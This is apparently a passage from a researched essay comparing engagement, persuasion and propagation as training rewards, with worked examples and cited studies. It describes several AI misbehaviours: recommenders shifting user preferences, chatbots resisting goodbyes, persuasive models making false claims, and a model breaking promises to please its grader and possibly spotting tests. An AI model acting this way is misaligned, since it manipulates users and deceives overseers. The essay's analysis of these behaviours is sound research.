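Viewing time, or how long an item is on the screen, is the most direct measure of engagement within a session, and it corrects the main fault of clicks. In 2012, YouTube began to recommend videos based on how long people spent watching them instead of the number of views, which misleading titles and thumbnails had easily attracted. Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's recommendations, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20%.

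Suppose YouTube shows two videos to 1,000 people each. The first has a misleading thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but viewers leave after 20 seconds, for a total of 33 minutes of viewing time. The second gets 40 clicks from people who stay for three minutes, for a total of 120 minutes. The second video does much better on viewing time even though it gets fewer clicks.

Creators could also inflate the new measure. If the second video's maker stretches it to twelve minutes, half the viewers might leave at once and the other half stay for eight minutes. Viewing time would rise to 160 minutes, although 20 people got nothing from the video. After the change, makers of long video game recordings did well, while animators, who might need weeks to produce two minutes, complained that they could no longer compete. These accounts come mostly from creators themselves, and viewing time was not the only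 reason to make longer videos, since for years YouTube allowed advertisements in the middle of a video only if it lasted at least ten minutes.

Viewing time increases even when a phone is left playing unwatched on a table. Time within a session can also rise without bringing people back. Chai found that the reward that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on whether users returned. Viewing time is a poor guide to persuasion as well. Users who lost Facebook's algorithmic feed in 2020 spent less time on Facebook, but their politics did not detectably change.

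Some kinds of language seem to increase both attention and sharing. *How Should Content Creators Narrate Their Content?* (Ghasemi, Astvansh and Sepehri, 2026) summarises two earlier studies. Berger and Milkman (2012) studied which *New York Times* articles readers emailed most and found that emotions that excite people, such as awe, made content more likely to spread. Berger, Moe and Schweidel (2023) studied about 600,000 reading sessions and found that anxious, exciting and hopeful language kept people reading, while sad language made them more likely to stop.

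Arousal helped in both studies, so a system trained on either outcome would probably learn to avoid a flat or gloomy tone. Berger, Moe and Schweidel also found that uncertainty held readers' attention, but it doesn't give them an obvious reason to share an article. The two studies used different articles, so they can't show how often the same wording helps one outcome and harms the other.

### Likes, replies and Facebook's change in 2018

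A like mainly records approval, as in PersuasionBench, and approval is not one of the three goals. Liking a post takes one tap, and the user may not have read past the headline. Seeing that a post has many likes doesn't seem to make people more likely to agree with it, except among the heaviest users of social media, according to Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023).

A reply is better evidence of attention, and on some platforms, such as X, the replier's followers may also see the post. But an argument can produce hundreds of replies without changing anyone's view.

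In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, the new weights were 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare without added text, and 30 for a substantial comment.

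According to the *Journal*, the head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Both had a reason to blame Facebook, and nobody compared them with similar publishers under the old formula. But their accounts match what one would expect from the weights, since quarrels were easier to start than friendly conversations and the comments they produced also counted.

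### Sharing without reading

A platform records a public share when a user reposts an item to their followers. Reposting is the first step in spreading the item further, so shares track propagation better than the signals above. The platform can't tell from a share alone whether anyone will see the repost or pass it on again. *Likes, comments, and shares of marine organism imagery on Facebook* reports that a statistical model of Facebook posts with pictures of sea creatures accounted for roughly 70% of the variation in likes but only 32% of the variation in shares. One likely reason is that a post's shares depend on who happens to share it early and how many followers they have.

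People also share things they haven't opened, though the best-known figure for this is usually misquoted. Gabielkov and colleagues estimated that 59% of the articles in their study got no clicks from Twitter at all. They had found the articles in a 1% sample of tweets, which mostly misses articles with few shares. An article with $s$ shares appears in such a sample with probability $1-0.99^s$, so they gave it a weight of

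$$\frac{1}{1-0.99^s}.$$

An article with one share counted 100 times, and one with 100 shares counted about 1.6 times. Without this correction, the figure was 22%.

Lumley (2018), in *Read me first?*, explains that the 59% counts unopened articles, not people, so it doesn't support the claim in news reports that most people share articles without reading them. Most of the unopened articles were probably never retweeted, and they accounted for only 15% of shares. Somebody may also have read an article on the newspaper's website and then tweeted a link that no one else opened.

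*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 75% of shares came from people who had not clicked on the link, based on an analysis of more than 35 million Facebook links from 2017 to 2020. The proportion was higher for politically extreme articles and for those that matched the user's own politics. Fact-checkers had found 2,969 of the links to be false, and people shared these more than 41 million times without opening them, according to Penn State, where Sundar works.

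People who share a link without clicking it may already know the story. Dolan (2024), in *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, raises this possibility and notes that the researchers had only aggregated data, so they could not follow individuals. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021), in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook*, describe two further limits of Facebook's link data. A "share" in the data means passing on somebody else's post, which leaves out the people who posted the link first and are more likely to have read it. The data also cover only links with about 100 public shares or more. Bailey and colleagues likewise found that large fractions of users reshared links without opening them, although a Facebook error had removed half of American users from the version of the data they used.

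If three-quarters of the people who reshare an article never open it, its text can directly influence only the other quarter. A system that wrote whole articles and was rewarded for shares would therefore learn mostly about headlines, pictures and summaries.

### Sharing without believing

People who have read a headline may also share it without thinking it is true. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed 1,015 Americans 36 real headlines from social media, half true and half false. They asked a random half of the participants whether each headline was accurate and the other half whether they would consider sharing it. The table shows how many percentage points two features of a headline added to the share of yes answers to each question.

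| Feature of the headline | "Accurate" | "Would share" |
|---|---|---|
| True instead of false | +55.9 | +5.9 |
| Favours the participant's party instead of the other | +10.1 | +19.3 |

Whether a headline was true affected people's accuracy ratings far more than its politics did, but its politics had more influence on whether they would consider sharing it. One false headline reported the arrest of more than 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51.1% of Republicans asked about sharing it said they would consider doing so.

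In a later experiment with 710 people, Pennycook and colleagues had some participants judge each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. They estimated that 51% of the willingness to share false headlines came from not thinking about accuracy, 33% from mistakenly believing the headline, and 16% from people who would knowingly share something false. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* reports a similar gap between sharing and accuracy for pandemic headlines.

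*Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* reports that people separated true from false better in their sharing decisions when asked to respond to "claims" to the best of their knowledge than when asked to consider "stories". The wording made no such difference when they judged accuracy. Some of the gap between how well people separate true from false when judging accuracy and when deciding what to share may therefore come from how researchers described the task.

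Belief still affects what people share. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* found that imagining a politically friendly Facebook group made people more willing to share stories that suited their side, true or false, but participants also gave believing a story as a crucial reason for sharing it. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* found that Chinese readers were more willing to share the particular false claims they had failed to recognise as false, although judging accuracy first may have influenced their answers about sharing.

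A share is weak evidence that someone believes a post, and weaker evidence that the post persuaded them. Pennycook and colleagues measured whether people thought a headline was accurate, but not whether they already believed its claim before seeing it.

### A feed without reshares

Shared posts might change the opinions of people who see them. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* by removing every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. About 23,000 users took part, and a control group kept the normal feed.

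People whose feeds had no reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user and the group without reshares spent 64% more, so removing reshares cut their time by about 5%.

Political attitudes did not measurably change. The margin of error for polarisation was about 0.03 standard deviations, so the study would probably have detected an effect the size of the 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues found for X's algorithmic feed, though the two studies measured different attitudes. News knowledge fell among the participants, but it is less certain that it would fall among Facebook users in general. Guess explains in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020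 Presidential Election* (2023) that more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so reshares left people better informed on balance. Reshares may therefore have changed some beliefs about what had happened without changing political opinions.

The experiment removed reshares only from participants' feeds. Their friends still saw reshares and could pass on what they had learned, so removing the feature for everyone might have a different effect. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, also point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. They were criticizing the study of chronological feeds, but the reshare experiment ran on the same dates. Its control group probably also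 saw less misinformation than usual, which would have left less for the removal of reshares to change.

### Private shares

When a user sends a post in a direct message or copies its link, they usually have a particular person in mind. A private share is therefore good evidence that the post is being passed on, and X gives copied links the largest positive weight in its published score. But a direct message may reach only one person, while a public repost may reach hundreds. A user may also copy a link only to save it for later, or send a post to a friend to laugh at it.

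Private sharing is also hard for outsiders to count. Researchers collected Facebook activity around papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*, including posts on private timelines, and found that 58.7% of the papers shared there had been shared outside public view, according to infoDOCKET's *How much research shared on Facebook is hidden from public view* (2019). Facebook can see those posts, but it cannot follow a link pasted into another company's messaging app. A reward based on its own records would therefore undervalue content that people mostly share through such apps.

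### User return and survey answers

User return is the best measure of engagement over weeks or months, because it counts people choosing to come back rather than just staying. It can rise for reasons unrelated to the content, such as an extra notification or the closure of a rival app. It is also hard to train on. Someone who sees 300 posts in a week and opens the app again on Monday provides one signal, and the developer has to guess which posts led them to return.

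Platforms get survey answers only from users who are asked and agree to reply, and what the answers measure depends on the question. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued" viewing time. Goodrow wrote that most people don't answer, so the company trained a model to predict what they would have said. Its predictions can be biased if the people who reply differ from those who don't. If half of a video's viewers enjoyed it and they are twice as likely to answer as the others, two-thirds of the answers will be favourable.

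Very general survey questions may not detect a change. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no measurable effect on users' well-being or on how meaningful they found their time there. It suggests asking about specific experiences with content instead.

### Why belief change is seldom a reward

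To measure persuasion, a platform would have to ask users about the belief in question and compare their answers with a control group's, but it can count clicks and likes without doing either.

The number of answers needed is large. If ratings on a scale have a standard deviation of $s$, and a post moves them by an average of $d$, the gap between the two groups reaches twice its standard error when each group has

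$$n=2\left(\frac{2s}{d}\right)^2$$

people. With a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale and an effect of 1 point, that is 7,200 people in each group, for one post and one belief. Asking people before they see the post as well would help. If their first ratings accounted for 80% of the variation in their later ones, 1,440 people per group would be enough. But few users volunteer for this. Facebook showed its invitation to the 2020 study to 14.6 million people, and 1.3% of them agreed to take part. In one of the sister experiments, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, the researchers invited participants to five surveys.

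A developer can sometimes train without a control group, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they trained a reward model to predict changes between two ratings. If the news moves everyone's opinion by the same amount, it doesn't affect which reply ranks highest. Training without a control group is harder for a feed, because the algorithm chooses who sees each post. People who see many posts against a vaccine may already have been growing more worried, in which case the developer would wrongly attribute the change to the posts.

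Asking people whether content is accurate also changes what they share. After Pennycook and colleagues had people rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline, those people were less willing to share false headlines. A platform that regularly asked users what they believed could reduce the sharing it was trying to measure.

The table compares the signals and marks the basis for each entry: E for a randomised experiment, M for measured behaviour without random assignment, and R for reasoning.

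| Signal | Engagement | Persuasion | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Start of attention only (R) | Poor (R) | Poor (M) |
| Viewing time | Good within a session (R), weaker for user return (E) | Poor (E) | Poor (R) |
| Like | Weak (R) | Poor (R) | Weak (R) |
| Reply | Fair (R) | Poor (R) | Fair if followers see replies (R) |
| Public share | Poor (M) | Poor (E) | Good for the first step (R) |
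| Private share | Weak (R) | Poor (R) | Good for the first step (R), but often hidden (M) |
| User return | Good over weeks or months (R) | Poor (R) | Poor (R) |
| Survey answer | Weak if the question is general (E) | Good with a question about the belief and a control group (E) | Weak unless it asks about sharing (R) |

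## How systems trained for each goal would behave differently

Suppose a campaign for a proposed bus lane shows each of three messages to a different group of 1,000 people. The first is a serial story about a commuter, the second is an argument for the lane, and the third is a slogan. The totals below assume constant rates and no overlap between audiences, as in the health agency example.

| Message | Time per view | Converted | Reproduction number | Total exposures | Total attention | Total converts |
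|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial story | 6 minutes | 1% | 0.1 | 1,111 | 6,667 minutes | 11 |
| Argued case | 2 minutes | 8% | 0.2 | 1,250 | 2,500 minutes | 100 |
| Slogan | 10 seconds | 0.5% | 0.95 | 20,000 | 3,333 minutes | 100 |

A system trained for engagement would write the story, and one trained for propagation would write the slogan. What a system trained for persuasion would write depends on how many rounds of copying the campaign counts. Among the first 1,000 viewers, the argument converts 80 people and the slogan converts 5. After ten rounds of copying, the argument has converted almost 100 people and the slogan 43. From the second round on, the slogan gets closer to the argument's total with every round but never overtakes it.

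The tie also depends on the slogan's exact reproduction number. At 0.94 it would convert 83 people in total, and at 0.96 it would convert 125.

Few real messages spread as well as this slogan. *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2016) reports the reproduction numbers of seven advertisements on the Huffington Post. One reached 0.97, but the others were between about 0.5 and 0.75. *This Post Won’t Go Viral* reports that in six domains only 1% to 6% of adoptions were more than one step from where the spread began. If the reproduction number $R$ were constant, that share would be $R^2$, so $R$ would be about 0.1 to 0.25. For the slogan, the share would be 90%.

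Real chains also end. In another of Watts and colleagues' examples, a television network gave a dollar to hurricane relief for each person who joined its campaign, and the chain of invitations stopped after 16 rounds. If the slogan's chain also stopped after 16 rounds, the slogan would convert 58 people, get less total attention than the argument, and lead only in exposures.

### What each reward would teach

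The table lists the behaviour each reward should encourage. "Untested" means that none of the cases shows a system learning the behaviour or isolates the behaviour's effect.

| Behaviour | Engagement | Persuasion | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Agree, up to a point | Disagree with people who aren't convinced | Agree with readers and their friends |
| Length | Long, with something left unfinished | Long enough for many claims | Fairly short |
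| When to stop | Delay the goodbye | When the user's view stops moving (untested) | Once the reader has shared (untested) |
| Accuracy | Avoid only the errors that drive users away (untested) | Make many claims, including some false ones | Fit the facts to the next audience |
| Audience | People likely to stay and return (untested) | Opponents and the undecided | Supporters with many contacts (untested) |
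| Personalisation | Extensive (untested) | Some, for a small gain | Fit a group rather than one person |
| Request | Come back (untested) | None | Pass this on |

A system trained for persuasion gains most by changing the minds of people who disagree. In the experiments against debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. A system trained for engagement has more reason to agree with people, although Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked extra flattery less. A system trained for propagation also has to appeal to the reader's friends, since a post in Coppolillo and colleagues' simulated network spreads only if it suits each person along the way.

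Length helps persuasion by making room for claims and engagement by filling time. Brevity helped the copied Facebook posts spread, but only weakly. Adamic and colleagues found that slightly shorter versions did better, but versions that had probably lost part of the message did worse. Long texts can also spread if they give people a strong enough reason to copy them, as chain letters have done.

Chatbot users often signal clearly that they want to stop. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the conversations with the most messages. A reward for session length would teach a model to respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking, as the companion apps' replies did. A reward for user return would teach it to avoid the tactics that made people want to quit. None of the persuasion experiments with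 people shows when a model would end a conversation on its own. A system trained for propagation would probably direct less content at a reader who has already shared, since few people posted the health-care message twice.

None of the three goals rewards truth for its own sake. The most persuasive settings in the 2025 experiments also produced more false claims than average. False details can also help a post spread. Adamic and colleagues describe an alert about an abducted child that circulated with the same car and number plate but placed the abduction in Kentucky, Quebec or elsewhere. Each version presumably seemed more urgent to people living near the place it named. For engagement, a pleasing falsehood might keep a user interested until they find out it is false, but nobody has measured how often users then fail to return.

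The best evidence on choosing an audience comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already had. All eight strategies worked, but giving facts about the issue changed attitudes the most and got the fewest signatures, fewer than helping people plan how they would act, for example.

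Sharing a post is also an action, so a system trained for propagation should probably look for existing supporters and give them something specific to do. The researchers measured signatures and donations but not sharing, so this is only a prediction.

Personalisation has been less useful than many people expected. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, information about the user added little to persuasion. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised and generic AI-written donation appeals got similar engagement, and falsely personalised ones got less. Close tailoring could reduce propagation, because a message written for one person may mean nothing to that person's friends. Versions of the health-care post spread because they suited whole groups, such as conservatives or people who liked beer.

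### Why the goals overlap

These differences are easy to exaggerate. Every message needs some attention before it can persuade anyone or be copied, and a garbled message about the bus lane would fail at all three goals. People who are convinced may also share more. If each convert leads to five extra exposures, the argument's reproduction number rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the slogan's from 0.95 to 0.975. Each message then eventually converts 200 people instead of 100, but after 16 rounds the argument has converted almost 200 and the slogan only 70.

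In that case, a system trained only for persuasion would also increase spread, and the story would fall further behind because it persuades so few people.

Some traits help with several goals at once. Exciting emotions kept people reading in one study and were associated with more sharing in another. When Akpinar and Berger built the product into an emotional story, people shared the advertisement and thought better of the brand. Enjoyment and persuasion can also rise or fall together. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI's messages to the length and speed of human ones, people found it less persuasive and less enjoyable.

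Even so, success at one goal is poor evidence of success at another. In the first petition experiment, the correlation between a conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions. That is too few versions to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer could not have used the attitude results to pick the version that produced the most signatures.

### When stronger optimisation separates them

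The goals should overlap most at the start of training, when there are obvious faults to fix. Clearer sentences, for example, help a reader stay, understand and repeat the point. Later, the goals compete for the same space. A short message has room for only one closing line, which can be a cliffhanger to keep the reader engaged, the strongest argument to persuade them, or a request to share the message.

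Work on proxies gives a more exact account of this. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the intended goal as

$$G=M+\xi,$$

where $M$ is the score that a system optimises and $\xi$ is the gap between the two. The question is what happens to the average of $G$ as a developer keeps only outputs with higher and higher values of $M$. In the benign case, $M$ and $G$ stop being correlated among the remaining outputs, but $G$ still rises. In the strong case, $G$ falls.

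According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), if extreme values of the score's error $\xi$ are much more common than extreme values of the goal $G$, the highest-scoring outputs are mostly ones that the score overrates, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful.

The same reasoning applies when one of the three goals is used as a proxy for another. Let $M$ be spread and $G$ the part of it that comes from being persuasive. Views of Tucker's video advertisements varied far more than the effect of each view, so the most-viewed video out of thousands would probably have spread for reasons other than persuasiveness. If the reason was outrageousness, which was associated with weaker persuasion in Tucker's data, selecting more strongly for views would make the selected videos less persuasive on average.

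A developer can limit the separation by rewarding both outcomes, as Cheng and colleagues did for engagement and low polarisation. This works only for outcomes the developer has thought to measure.

### One goal as a means to another

A system trained for one goal can also learn to pursue another as a means to it. For example, a recommendation system trained for long-term engagement can increase engagement by changing what its users like and care about. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how such systems have an incentive to move people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that a system can predict its users better by making them more predictable. A user who has come to care only about the bus lane is easier to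 serve than one with thirty interests, because they will open every post about it.

The evidence for deliberate steering of this kind comes from simulations. In the first of those papers, recommenders that kept preference changes within limits judged safe still generated engagement, so a developer may be able to remove the incentive to steer users without giving up engagement as the goal.

Engagement can be a means to persuasion, but a weak one without an opportunity to argue. Velez and colleagues gave people four weeks to get used to their chatbot, and trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of covert remarks then had very little effect, partly because the subject seldom came up. Forcing the subject into conversations can make the steering obvious, as it did in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in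 conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics. A system that needs the same users next month therefore has reason to argue less today, even if persuasion is its only goal.

With the spiral personas, long conversations may have led users to adopt a belief, and the belief may have led them to post publicly. Propagation can also serve persuasion, as when the campaign chooses the slogan because it hopes for 100 converts.

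A system should drop a means that has stopped helping but keep pursuing its goal. If the campaign's system asks readers to share its content only to win converts, it should stop asking a reader when everyone that reader knows already supports the bus lane, while a system trained for propagation would keep asking.

### Finding out which goal a system has

Knowing what a developer rewarded is not enough to tell which goal a system learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right.

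Watching a system's ordinary behaviour helps identify its goal, but several goals can explain the same conversation. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted users' messages into five types and the chatbots' replies into seven, then calculated which reward would best explain the replies. They point out that this method cannot recover the reward used in training.

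Over four weeks, GPT-4.1's replies to distressed users included fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within rather than from outside events, the replies also increasingly set boundaries or referred users elsewhere instead of challenging them. One would expect training for engagement to reduce challenges but increase questions, since questions keep a conversation going.

A better test puts the goals in conflict. Højmark and colleagues studied whether a model did what its developer wanted or what was rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two usually match, so the researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents in which they differed. A late training version of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke a promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the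 time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Nobody has run such a test for engagement, persuasion and propagation, but the situations are easy to construct.

| Situation | Trained for engagement | Trained for persuasion | Trained for propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convinced user says goodbye | Gives a reason to stay or return | Lets the user go | Asks the user to tell a friend |
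| A user loves arguing but never changes position | Keeps arguing | Stops trying | Continues only if others may see or share it |
| It can write to a silent opponent or to a supporter with 10,000 followers | Picks whoever will talk longer | Picks the opponent | Picks the supporter |

The second column of predictions assumes that the system is rewarded for changing one listener's belief. If the reward also counted converts among the listener's friends, a system trained for persuasion would also ask the convinced user to tell someone, and might pick the supporter. To distinguish this system from one trained for propagation, researchers could offer it a choice between a larger audience that would share the message without believing it and a smaller audience that would believe it but tell nobody.

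A capable model may recognise such a choice as a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. Researchers would therefore do better to vary these conditions during ordinary use, for example by removing the share button for a random group of users and checking whether the system's writing changes. They would also need to record viewing time, beliefs compared with a control group, and new exposures separately, since an increase in any of these could raise a single engagement score.
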